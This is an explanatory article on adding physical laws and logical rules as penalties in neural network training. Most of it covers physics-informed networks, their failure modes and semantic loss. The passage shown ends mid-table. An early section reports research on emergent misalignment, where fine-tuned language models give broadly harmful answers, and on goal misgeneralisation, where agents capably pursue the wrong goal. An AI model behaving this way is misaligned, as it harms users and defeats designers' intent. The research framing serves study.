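# Physical laws and logical rules as constraints in neural network training, and whether they prevent harmful generalisation

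## What a training constraint is and what harmful generalisation means

A training constraint is a rule from outside the training data that engineers impose on a neural network while it learns. It may be a law of physics, such as the conservation of energy, or a rule of logic, such as "anything labelled a dog is also an animal". Scientists add such rules because data are often scarce and because the rules still hold in conditions that nobody has measured yet. Some AI researchers add terms of the same general form to the training objective of language models, hoping to keep the models from behaving harmfully in situations that their training never covered.

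### Networks, objectives and penalties

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by some of these parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs to another. Climate emulators and chatbots both fit this description and differ mainly in their inputs and outputs.

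The training objective, or loss, is a single number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers in the data. For numerical predictions, the loss is usually the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. For a language model, which predicts the next piece of text, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the text that came next.

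Gradient descent then lowers the loss step by step. The computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly (the gradient) and moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data, and training repeats the step a very large number of times.

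A low training loss is rarely enough to determine what a network has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that two settings of the parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Which one training finds depends on the biases of the architecture and training method, and partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values.

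A regulariser is a term that designers add to the objective in order to tilt that choice:

total loss = data loss + λ × penalty

The number λ is the regulariser's weight. At zero the penalty has no effect; at very high values it dominates and the data have little influence. Weight decay, a common regulariser, penalises large parameters. Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026) explain in *VERaiPHY* that minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable parameters given the data, with the regulariser acting as the prior, meaning whatever the designer believed before seeing any data. In physics-informed training, the penalty measures how badly the network's output violates a known equation. Grosso and colleagues write that such a network can in principle extrapolate beyond its data, but that users should always validate the extrapolation.

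The same formula appears in work on language models. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference penalty, which compares the model in training with an earlier copy presumed to be safe and penalises differences in the probabilities that the two assign to the next piece of text. A conservation law is a statement about the world that a prediction either satisfies or doesn't. A reference penalty instead discourages any change in behaviour, good or bad, which is why Kaczér and colleagues warn that it could also block the learning of a harmless new task. Success with one kind of regulariser is therefore weak evidence for another, even when their formulas match.

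### Soft and hard constraints

Suppose a network must predict how 100 units of incoming energy divide between the air and the ground, and it answers 60 and 38. The two numbers should add up to 100, so the prediction has a residual of 2, which is the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss, equal to the residual times a weight. Gradient descent reduces the residual, but some of it remains wherever removing it would increase the error on the data by more than it would reduce the penalty.

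A hard constraint rules out that trade. The designer has the network predict only the 60 and subtracts it from 100 to get the other number, so the total is 100 whatever the parameters are. This guarantees only the total. If the true split is 50 and 50, the network now returns 60 and 40, which conserves energy but gets both numbers wrong.

Beucler, Rasp and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling*, built soft and hard versions of an emulator, a fast network that imitates a slow simulation, in this case of clouds. The emulator took in 304 numbers describing the state of the atmosphere and predicted 218 describing what the clouds do to it, subject to four conservation laws covering heat energy, mass and two kinds of radiation. The soft version minimised a weighted mix of the residual and the mean squared error. The hard version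 predicted 214 of the outputs and solved the four conservation equations for the other four. Small violations matter here because the warming influence of carbon dioxide is of the order of one watt per square metre, and a network that creates or destroys energy on that scale can obscure the effect the climate model is meant to study.

Logical rules allow the same choice. In what *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) calls *soft encoding*, the rule becomes a loss, while a hard encoding builds the rule into the architecture. Soft encoding lets the network find a compromise when the data and the rule contradict each other, which the paper considers an advantage. This helps if the rule is only roughly true, but it is a disadvantage if the rule is a safety requirement. There are also intermediate designs. *Knowledge Integration in Differentiable Models* (2026), which concerns a generator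 connected to a large power grid, orders its methods from loose structural assumptions through penalties on residuals to hard architectural constraints.

Another weakness of soft constraints is that training computes the penalty only on the inputs it uses. *From Specification to Architecture* (2026) points out that a network may therefore satisfy the rule throughout its training data and break it when the inputs change, because nothing in the network's structure prevents the violation.

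### Inputs unlike the training data

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from conditions that differ from those of the training data. Climate modelling is a clear example, because modellers train an emulator on the atmosphere of recent decades specifically to use it for a warmer one.

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, checked that the distribution of atmospheric conditions has shifted over time. They divided the global record from 1979 to 2025 into five periods and compared each later period with the first, using rainfall, air temperature, moisture and a measure of air pressure at altitude. One of their measures, the energy distance, is based on how much larger the typical gap is between samples from different periods than between samples from the same period. It is zero only if the two periods have the same distribution. The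 evidence of a shift was stronger for periods further from the 1980s.

When the climate changes, the mix of inputs changes, but the physical laws relating inputs to outcomes do not. This is the best reason to expect a physical constraint to help, because the law remains valid where the data run out. Without such a constraint, networks often do poorly. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) reports that neural schemes for convection (the rising of warm, moist air) often have limited ability to extrapolate to climates absent from their training. Beucler and colleagues warmed the surface of a simulated, ocean-covered planet by 4 degrees everywhere, which raised its tropics to temperatures absent from their emulator's training data.

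Language models are typically given unfamiliar inputs after fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks, then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Nearly everything a user might ask is out-of-distribution relative to those 6,000 tasks.

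The parallel with the climate case is imperfect in two ways. The language model had already learned a great deal about politics and daily life before fine-tuning, so the open question is how fine-tuning changed its existing behaviour. Also, no equation separates harmful answers from harmless ones, whereas an energy balance can rule out impossible atmospheres.

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after developers fine-tune a language model on a narrow set of bad examples. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

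### Inaccuracy and competent harm

"Failure to generalise" can mean two very different things. In new conditions, a model may become inaccurate or unable to do its task, or it may remain competent but do something harmful.

The difference is easiest to see in games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which only reaching a coin earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Its skill carried over to the new levels, but it no longer used that skill for what the designers intended.

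Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for one that took the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and piled up negative rewards, although those rewards were among the things it could observe. Standing still would have scored about zero. Competence made the result worse than helplessness would have, and Langosco and colleagues generalise the point: an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable one risks only accidents. ("Only" is a little generous, since an inaccurate flood forecast can kill people too.)

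Harmful generalisation means harmful behaviour in situations outside the training data, caused by what the model learned from that data. It need not involve a goal. Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from the CoinRun kind of failure because the harm is diffuse and serves no single aim. But the model must still work, so incoherent answers don't count as harm. In their tests, one automated judge scored how harmful an answer was, a similar judge scored how coherent it was, and they discarded the incoherent ones.

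A method that reduces inaccuracy may not reduce harm. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent with two learned parts, one that predicts the outcome of each action and one that scores how desirable that outcome is. Improving the predictor will probably make the agent less clumsy in new situations. But if the scorer is systematically wrong, a better predictor may make matters worse, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong goal. A law of physics applies to the predictor, since it describes what will happen and not what should happen.

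The argument is limited, because a climate emulator has no goals to get wrong, and Langosco and colleagues concede that capability and goals are hard to separate in networks that simply learn to match labelled examples. One could also argue that both failures have the same cause, which is that several solutions fit the training data and training found the wrong one. A regulariser is meant to influence which solution training finds, so it might help with either failure.

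A constraint might prevent harmful generalisation, but only if it separates the solution the designer wants from the one the designer fears. The CoinRun agent improved greatly when researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, because in those levels running right was no longer the same as fetching the coin. A rule against passing through walls would not have helped, because an agent that fetches the coin and one that runs past it both obey that rule. Conservation of energy likewise doesn't prevent most kinds of harm. For example, an accurate model of how a gas spreads through a building is equally useful to a safety inspector and a poisoner.

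In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked a model each question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias, where the model goes wrong the same way every time, and variance, where it goes wrong differently from one attempt to the next. In models from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer. Hägele and colleagues expect that failures of future systems will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and less often the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, reliability matters more to safety than the CoinRun example suggests. But the split between bias and variance doesn't measure harm. A model that names the same wrong capital city 30 times shows only bias and is harmless, while a model with high variance could cause a different serious harm at each attempt.

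### Three claims to keep apart

The statement that constraints make AI "generalise safely" runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that constraints make predictions more accurate out of distribution. Testing it means training the same network with and without the constraint and comparing the errors in new conditions. These errors can be misleading, because a warmer climate may be harder for any model to predict. Stanley-Clamp and colleagues account for this by dividing the error of an emulator trained in other conditions by the error of one trained in the test conditions. A ratio near one means that the change in conditions added little error.

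Another claim is that constraints stop harmful behaviour from spreading beyond the training examples that produced it. To test this, researchers have to fine-tune a model on bad examples with and without the constraint, ask it about unrelated subjects, and score harm and coherence separately. They must also check that the model can still learn something useful, because a constraint strong enough to stop the model from learning anything would also stop harm from spreading, but the resulting model would be useless.

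The most ambitious claim is that constraints encourage ethical reasoning. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) makes this claim for a loss term based on the model's own judgement of whether its conduct is ethical. The evidence would have to show that the model reasons about right and wrong in cases unlike those it trained on, and that this reasoning changes what it does. Harmless answers alone are not enough, since a model may give them because training penalised harmful wording or because it refuses anything doubtful.

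## Writing a physical law as a penalty and checking that it holds

The most direct way to train a network on a physical law is to penalise it for breaking the equation. The convection equation is simple enough to show the whole procedure. It describes something that a current carries along at constant speed, such as dye in a steady stream:

u_t + b·u_x = 0

Here u is the amount of dye, above or below its average, at position x and time t. Its rate of change over time is u_t, its slope along the stream is u_x, and the speed of the current is b. Equations like this, which relate rates of change with respect to several variables, are called partial differential equations. If the dye starts out as the wave sin(x), the exact solution is sin(x − b·t), the same wave carried downstream. In the usual test, x runs from 0 to 2π, t runs from 0 to 1, and the two ends of the stream join in a ring. At b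 = 30, the wave travels round the ring almost five times.

### From an equation to a loss

The network takes x and t as inputs and returns one number, û, which is its estimate of u. The designer begins by moving every term of the law to one side, which gives the residual:

f(x, t) = û_t + b·û_x

The next step is to choose the collocation points, the pairs of x and t at which training computes f. These points need no measurements, so only the available computing power limits their number. They can form a regular grid or be chosen at random.

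The residual contains derivatives of the network's output, and automatic differentiation supplies them. A network is a chain of simple operations whose derivatives are known, so the software can combine them by the chain rule and get û_t and û_x with no error except rounding. The same technique computes the gradient for training, but there it differentiates with respect to the parameters and here with respect to the inputs. It also restricts the choice of unit. The common ReLU unit has a graph of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero and a law containing second derivatives gets no grip on it. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, therefore prefer the smooth tanh function, which most designers use. (PINN is short for physics-informed neural network.)

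A zero residual does not identify the solution, because a wave of any shape satisfies the equation as long as it moves at speed b. The designer therefore adds a term for the initial condition, which fixes u at t = 0, and one for the boundary condition, which here makes the two ends of the ring agree. Measurements, if there are any, contribute another term. The full loss is

loss = λ_f·F + λ_0·I + λ_b·B + λ_d·D

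where

- F is the mean of f(x, t)² over the collocation points;
- I is the mean of (û(x, 0) − sin x)² over a set of positions at t = 0;
- B is the mean of (û(0, t) − û(2π, t))² over a set of times;
- D is the mean of (û(x, t) − measured value)² over the measurements.

The designer has to set the four weights λ before training, and in many papers they are all 1. Training then proceeds as for any other network, though usually with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps and gradients to choose better steps than plain gradient descent.

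### Adding a law to data and replacing data with a law

Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, but the idea is older. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (Basir, 2022) traces it to Dissanayake and Phan-Thien, who in 1994 trained a network to minimise the sum of an equation's residual and its boundary error, and to van Milligen and colleagues, who independently did much the same for a plasma. Lagaris and colleagues soon tried a hard constraint instead, writing the solution in a form that automatically satisfied the boundary conditions.

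By 2017 standard software could differentiate a network automatically, and the residual in Raissi and colleagues' main example, Burgers' equation, takes a few lines of Python. The equation is a simplified model of fluid flow in which a smooth wave steepens almost into a shock. With 100 points on the initial and boundary conditions and 10,000 collocation points, the network's relative error (the size of the error divided by the size of the true solution) was 0.067%. But more collocation points did not always reduce the error. With the same 100 points, raising the number of collocation points from 2,000 to 4,000 increased the error from 7% to 27%, and 7,000 points gave about the same error as 10,000. Raissi and colleagues acknowledged that training was not guaranteed to find the best solution.

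They called the residual term a "regularization mechanism", but that description fits the method only when the law supplements measurements. *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017), by the same team, combined a law with measurements to discover the equation itself. In the convection case, this could mean finding an unknown b.

When there are no measurements, λ_d is zero, the law replaces the data, and the network is an equation solver. Andersen and Matsubara (2026) point out in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* that the residual is then the objective itself and does not regularise anything.

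A designer who has measurements can hold some back and choose the loss weights that give the best predictions of them. When solving an equation, the designer has nothing to hold back because the solution is unknown, and Basir concludes that this makes the method impractical for solving equations. This is too strong, because the designer can still compute the residual at new points without knowing the solution. However, the residual is of little help in deciding how heavily to weight it against the initial condition.

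### Two wrong answers with the same loss

The convection equation at b = 30 shows why the weights matter. Suppose that the network returns sin(x − 29t), a wave that moves slightly too slowly. Its time derivative is −29·cos(x − 29t) and its slope is cos(x − 29t), so

f = −29·cos(x − 29t) + 30·cos(x − 29t) = cos(x − 29t)

The mean of a squared cosine over a full cycle is 0.5, so F = 0.5. The other terms are zero because the wave matches the initial condition exactly and has the same value at both ends.

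Now suppose that the network returns zero everywhere. This function is constant in time and space, so its residual is zero at every point. Its mean squared error at the start is the mean of sin²(x), which is again 0.5. With equal weights, the two answers have the same total loss. The zero function has the lower residual, although its relative error is 100% and the slow wave's is about 56%. Doubling λ_f makes the zero function's total loss lower than the slow wave's, and halving λ_f makes it higher. The true solution has zero loss at any weight, so the weights would hardly matter if training always reached it.

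The example also suggests why fast currents are hard to learn. A network that has learned the initial wave but not yet its motion returns sin(x) at all times, which gives a loss of b²/2, or 450 when b = 30. The zero function's loss is 900 times smaller. Early in training, flattening the wave therefore reduces the loss far more than keeping it and slowly getting it to move. Networks that fail on this equation tend to return the right wave near t = 0 and values near zero afterwards.

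### Why training fails

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained networks on the convection equation at a range of speeds, with at least ten random starts for each. The networks did well at low speeds, but above b = 10 Krishnapriyan and colleagues report a relative error of almost 100%, no better than predicting zero. (Their table shows a more gradual rise, from 75% at b = 20 to 90% at 30 and 96% at 40.)

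They blamed the loss landscape, the surface formed by plotting the loss against the parameters. Training moves downhill on this surface. At b = 1 it was smooth around the trained network, but at higher speeds it became ragged, and they concluded that training had got stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small step leads uphill. Changing the weight of the residual did not solve the problem. A lower weight made the surface smoother, but the resulting solutions violated the equation.

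Their main remedy was a curriculum. They trained a network at a low speed, used its parameters to start training at a slightly higher speed, and repeated this until they reached the target speed. At b = 30 this cut the error from 90% to 2%. They also tried solving the equation over one short time interval after another, which cut the error from 74% to about 10% at b = 30. The curriculum's success showed that the network was large enough to represent the solution. It is weaker evidence about the loss landscape, because a good starting point could help with almost any fault in training.

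In *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026) later found simpler landscapes for two other problems, one of them the deformation of a rubber-like solid. The loss surface was smooth and bowl-shaped near the solution. They suggest that this may be because they had built the boundary conditions into the network, which left the loss with no competing terms.

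Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, challenged the landscape explanation on the convection equation itself, at b = 50. They trained networks from 2,000 random starts, and every one failed. They argue that if the right and wrong answers lay in separate hollows, some of the networks should have started near the right one. They then switched a failed network from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic and resumed training. The loss fell a little further without rising first, and the error dropped steeply.

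The worked example fits this result. The wave a·sin(x − 30t), which has the right speed but reduced height, satisfies the law exactly, and its mean squared error on the initial condition is (1 − a)²/2. As a rises from 0 to 1, the wave changes from the zero function to the true solution and the loss falls steadily from 0.5 to 0. Training could therefore follow this path with the loss always decreasing, provided that the network can represent the waves in between.

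On this account, training stops early because of rounding. In the set-up that Xu and colleagues describe, L-BFGS stops when a step changes the parameters by less than 0.0000001. But 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, so a smaller change rounds to zero and the optimiser stops as if it had converged. The gaps are wider for larger parameters. The failed convection networks had an average loss of 0.013, compared with 0.000005 for 64-bit training.

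Andersen and Matsubara proposed a third explanation, that the network overfits to the collocation points, so the residual is small at those points and large between them. To test this, they compared the loss on the small grid used in training with the loss on a test set of 10,000 random points inside the domain and 10,000 more on each boundary and initial condition. This comparison does not require knowing the true solution. It is routine elsewhere in machine learning, but they had not seen it in the literature on physics-informed networks. On the convection equation, with 400 training points inside the domain and 32-bit arithmetic, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed high. Plots showed the residual dipping at the collocation points and rising again on either side.

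One such solution, easily constructed by hand, equals sin(x) at t = 0, shrinks steadily to zero by t = 0.05 and stays there. If the earliest collocation points lie at t = 0.05 or later, the residual is zero at all of them. The function also matches the initial condition and has equal values at both ends of the x range, so its training loss is zero, the same as for the true solution. But its mean squared residual over the whole domain is 17.5, all of it from the thin strip that the points missed. This figure grows without limit as the drop gets faster.

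Doumèche and colleagues proved that ordinary networks can come arbitrarily close to functions of this kind, so the training loss can approach zero while the true loss grows to infinity. Their proof uses the heat equation but extends to the equations for convection, waves and fluid flow, and it holds wherever the collocation points are placed. The problem can remain even when the network is also trained on measurements. In another of their examples, a network has to reconstruct the path of an object slowing down under friction from ten noisy measurements. A staircase-shaped function passes through all ten and is flat at every collocation point, so the object appears to be at rest there, which satisfies the law exactly.

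Langer (2026), in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants*, showed more generally that, for a wide enough network and any finite set of points, a loss that has a minimiser has infinitely many, some of them arbitrarily far from the true solution. Langer also studied a variant that estimates derivatives from differences between neighbouring grid values. If the grid version of the equation has a single solution, every network with zero loss matches it on the grid, though not necessarily between grid points.

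These theorems show that bad solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. The evidence that it does comes from two runs on the wave equation, which describes a vibrating string. Xu and colleagues had solved it with 64-bit arithmetic on a grid of 101 × 101 points. Andersen and Matsubara kept the 64-bit arithmetic but cut the grid to 12 × 12 points, and training failed, with the residual smallest exactly at the collocation points. If low precision were the only cause of failure, training on the smaller grid should still have worked.

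Their remedy is to penalise the residual's gradient as well as its size, by adding

(λ_r/2) × mean of (f_x² + f_t²) over the collocation points

where f_x and f_t are the rates at which the residual changes with position and time. The initial and boundary terms get similar additions. A residual that is small at a point and also flat there will usually stay small for some distance around it. With this penalty, the 144-point run succeeded. The extra derivatives roughly double the cost of each step in theory, but the network needs fewer points and, in their convection runs, fewer steps.

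The gradient penalty does not detect the function that dies away by t = 0.05, because that function is zero around every later collocation point and so its residual is flat there too. The penalty seems instead to make such solutions harder for training to reach. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, has better theoretical support, because sudden drops require very large parameters. Doumèche and colleagues proved that with a suitable amount of it, minimising the training loss also minimises the true loss as the number of points grows without limit. But the amount their theorem prescribes falls very slowly as points are added. For the equations of fluid flow and a network with two hidden layers, the weight is still about 0.92 at 10,000 points, which is a heavy penalty. In Andersen and Matsubara's convection runs, weight decay also prevented the failure, but it took more steps and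 left a higher test loss than the gradient penalty.

The table gives relative errors for four standard test equations. The figures for 32-bit and 64-bit training without the gradient penalty come from Xu and colleagues, and the figures for training with it come from Andersen and Matsubara.

| Equation | 32-bit, 10,201 points | 64-bit, 10,201 points | 64-bit with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
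| Convection (b = 50) | 69% | 0.59% | 0.0005% (400 points) |
| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% | 0.001% (256 points) |
| Wave | 27% | 0.80% | 0.04% (144 points) |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 1.6% | 0.01% (4,096 points) |

The two teams used different networks and training schedules, so the gradient penalty may not deserve credit for the whole improvement.

The best explanation depends on the equation and the number of points. On small grids, overfitting best explains the failures for convection and waves. The gradient penalty fixed the convection failure even in 32-bit arithmetic, and higher precision did not fix the wave equation failure on 144 points. On the dense grid, precision was an obstacle for both equations, since changing it was enough to make training succeed. Each team mostly tested the conditions in which its own explanation holds, so the explanations conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

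The difficulty in solving the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes materials separating into regions with sharp borders, is mainly numerical precision. In Andersen and Matsubara's 32-bit run, training and test loss both stalled but stayed close together, which doesn't suggest overfitting. With 64-bit precision, the network solved the equation without any gradient penalty, although some overfitting appeared late in training.

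Training on the dense grid also seems to have stalled for the reaction equation, which describes a substance growing until it saturates. Xu and colleagues report a training loss of 0.199 at 32-bit precision, whereas overfitting would have produced a low training loss. The zero function also satisfies this equation and would have a loss of about 0.22 with equal weights, so the network had barely improved on predicting zero everywhere.

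All of these remedies can fail on harder equations. Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, modelled high-frequency sound in molten metal with the Helmholtz equation. Five established network designs typically failed even with 64-bit arithmetic and a stronger optimiser than standard L-BFGS. The team's own design, a shallow network made of polynomials, reached errors of around 1%. For the third vibration mode of a steel beam, that network's error was 0.0014% with both 64-bit arithmetic and the stronger optimiser, but 100% or more if either was missing.

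In Basir's test case, a network learned the solution from labelled examples but failed when trained on the law. Basir blamed mismatched scales and noisy gradients, which may have contributed, but the collocation points were also too far apart. The solution drops from 0.5 to −0.5 within a few millionths of the domain's width, and the 2,048 evenly spaced points were about 500 millionths apart. None of them fell inside the drop, so the network could not have learned from the residual where the drop belonged.

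### Checks to run

All of these checks apply inside the range of x and t that the collocation points cover. Predictions beyond that range need separate tests.

1. Compute the residual at several thousand new random points and compare it with the training residual, and do the same for the initial and boundary terms. If the test values are much higher, the network has overfitted, and more points, a gradient penalty or weight decay may help. If both are high and have stopped falling, look at the precision, the optimiser and the network design instead. It also helps to plot the residual along a line through several collocation points and look for dips.

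2. Work out what a trivial answer would cost. For the convection example the zero function costs 0.5, so a loss of 0.4 is a failure, however smoothly the curve descended.

3. Find out why the optimiser stopped, and repeat the run in 64-bit arithmetic. Andersen and Matsubara judged progress over 100 steps at a time, so that one tiny step would not end the run.

4. Repeat the training from several random starts and report the typical result. Morrow and colleagues used the median of five, and found that designs which usually failed on the Helmholtz equation occasionally did better from a lucky start.

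5. Vary the number of points and the size of the network separately. *Towards solving General Relativity with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) does this for a simulated gauge wave, a standard test in that field. Fewer points or a smaller network made the solution worse and a larger network improved its long-term accuracy, while extra points changed little, which suggests that the original number was enough for that network.

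6. Test the whole procedure on a problem with a known answer. The designer can lower b until training is easy, or choose a solution first, substitute it into the equation and add whatever source term makes it exact. Morrow and colleagues used this second method to make easy and hard versions of a two-dimensional Allen–Cahn equation.

7. Check a quantity that does not appear in the loss. In the convection example, the mean of u² around the ring should stay at 0.5 at all times. The zero function fails this test immediately. The wave that moves at speed 29 passes it, so one such quantity is not enough.

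8. Do not treat a small residual as a small error, especially over long times. The wave sin(x − 29.9t) has a mean squared residual of only 0.005. At t = 1 it is about 10% wrong, but by t = 31 its crests are where the troughs should be.

9. Where a conventional solver exists, compare against it. Langer notes that on common test problems physics-informed networks still do not beat standard numerical methods in accuracy or speed. For one of their equations, Morrow and colleagues needed a reference solution to measure the networks' errors, and a conventional solver produced it in a tenth of a second.

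## Writing a logical rule as a penalty

Training can gradually shrink the residual of a conservation law, but a finished answer either obeys a logical rule or breaks it. Gradient descent requires a measure of whether a small change to the parameters would bring the network closer to obeying the rule, and a pass-or-fail result does not provide one. Engineers therefore apply the rule before the answer is final, using the probabilities a classifier gives each label, because these can change gradually. They either calculate the probability that the rule will hold or replace true and false with degrees of truth.

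### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, calculated the probability. (They are not the team that tested 64-bit arithmetic.) Suppose that a network gives the labels dog, cat and horse probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that exactly one label should apply. Imagine settling each label separately by tossing a biased coin that comes up "yes" with the given probability. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outcome obeys the rule:

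L(rule, p) = −log Σ_x [ Π p_i (over labels true in x) × Π (1 − p_i) (over labels false in x) ]

The sum runs over every combination x of true and false labels that satisfies the rule. Here there are three:

- dog only: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- cat only: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- horse only: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The probabilities add up to 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582 = 0.541. In the other 41.8% of cases, the coins would give no label or more than one.

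A slight rise in the probability of "dog" increases the total by 0.46 times as much, while a slight rise in "cat" or "horse" reduces it by 0.39 or 0.38 times as much. Gradient descent therefore raises the probability of "dog" and lowers the other two. The rule doesn't specify which label is right, so in this case the penalty raises the label that is already most probable. If the picture shows a cat, the penalty on its own makes the network more confident in the wrong label.

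Xu and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, semantic loss is the only function with a short list of desirable properties. It is zero when the network is certain of an answer that obeys the rule. A stricter rule never has a lower loss, and two wordings of the same rule always have the same loss. If the rule is "the label is dog", semantic loss is −log p, where p is the network's probability for "dog". This is the ordinary cross-entropy for a labelled example. Semantic loss is added to the training objective like any other soft constraint.

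The benefit depends on how much information the rule adds to the labels. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, the "exactly one" rule raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Most of this gain seems to have come from pushing the network towards confident predictions, because a simpler, non-logical penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3%. With labels for every image, the rule made almost no difference (99.34% without it and 99.36% with it), since a network that fits the labels already satisfies the rule.

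Xu and colleagues saw larger effects with complicated rules. In one task, a network had to find the shortest route between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing, by answering yes or no for each edge. The rule was that the chosen edges must form a valid path. On unseen grids, the penalty increased the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9% and the share of correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%, while accuracy on single edges fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. With the penalty, about 41% of the answers were valid paths but wrong, and 30% still broke the rule, even though the test grids were of the same kind as the training grids. As Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024) note in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, the network does not use the rule when it makes a prediction, which is why violations remain.

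More recent tests show a similar pattern. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), semantic loss raised F1 (an accuracy score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both misses and false alarms) by at most 0.02 on average. Most of the gains came from the most constrained tasks, such as Sudoku, where F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15.

### The cost of counting

Adding up the probabilities of all the satisfying combinations is called weighted model counting. This is easy for "exactly one of three", which has three such combinations, but the number of combinations to consider doubles with every yes-or-no variable, and the grid's 24 edges give about 16.8 million. Weighted model counting is #P-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for every rule, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

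The usual remedy is to compile the rule once, before training, into a circuit of AND and OR gates. The compiler arranges the circuit so that the inputs to each AND gate involve different variables and no two inputs to an OR gate can be true together. Software can then replace every AND with multiplication and every OR with addition, feed in the network's probabilities at the bottom and read the probability that the rule holds at the top. A second pass from top to bottom gives the gradient. Both passes take time proportional to the size of the circuit. Many useful rules have small circuits, but in the worst case the circuit grows exponentially.

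The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent given the input, like separate coin tosses, which can push the network towards false confidence. Suppose that a blurred picture is equally likely to show a dog or a cat, and never shows both. The correct probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, but independent outputs with these probabilities satisfy the rule "exactly one" only half the time, so the loss is 0.693. Assigning probability 1 to "dog" and 0 to "cat" reduces the loss to zero, even though the evidence is evenly split.

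### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic avoids the counting by giving every statement a truth value between 0 and 1 and replacing the logical connectives with simple arithmetic. In the Łukasiewicz version, "not a" is 1 − a, "a and b" is max(a + b − 1, 0), and "a or b" is min(a + b, 1). Logic Tensor Networks, a well-known system of this kind, treat each predicate as a network that returns a truth value, and training maximises the overall truth of a set of formulas. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) lists uses including interpreting images, recommending products to new customers and supporting medical decisions. It also adds rules about order in time, such as "if the digit is complete in one video frame, it is complete in the next".

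The truth value is quick to calculate, but it depends on how the rule is worded. Suppose the probabilities are again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If "exactly one" is written as "dog and not cat and not horse, or cat and not dog and not horse, or horse and not dog and not cat", the Łukasiewicz formulas give it a truth value of 0.4. If it is written as "at least one of the three, and no two together", which means the same thing, the truth value is 1. Any three probabilities that add up to 1 make this second version fully true, so it gives the network no training signal. Xu and colleagues had this problem with two fuzzy encodings they tried on the digits. One was always exactly 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither gave a usable signal.

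DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics) uses a different scale, on which 0 means true and larger numbers mean worse violations. According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), DL2 translates "x ≤ y" as max(x − y, 0), "and" as addition and "or" as multiplication. It rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B" before translating it.

The rule "if it is a dog, it is an animal" shows how much the choice matters. Let d and a be the probabilities of "dog" and "animal". For the fuzzy versions, the loss is 1 minus the truth value. DL2 works with comparisons, so the rule becomes "if d is above 0.5, a is at least 0.5". Training lowers a probability when its gradient is positive and raises it when the gradient is negative.

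| Translation | Loss at d = 0.9, a = 0.4 | Gradient for d, a | Loss at d = 0.6, a = 0.7 | Gradient for d, a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss: −log(1 − d + d·a) | 0.777 | +1.30, −1.96 | 0.198 | +0.37, −0.73 |
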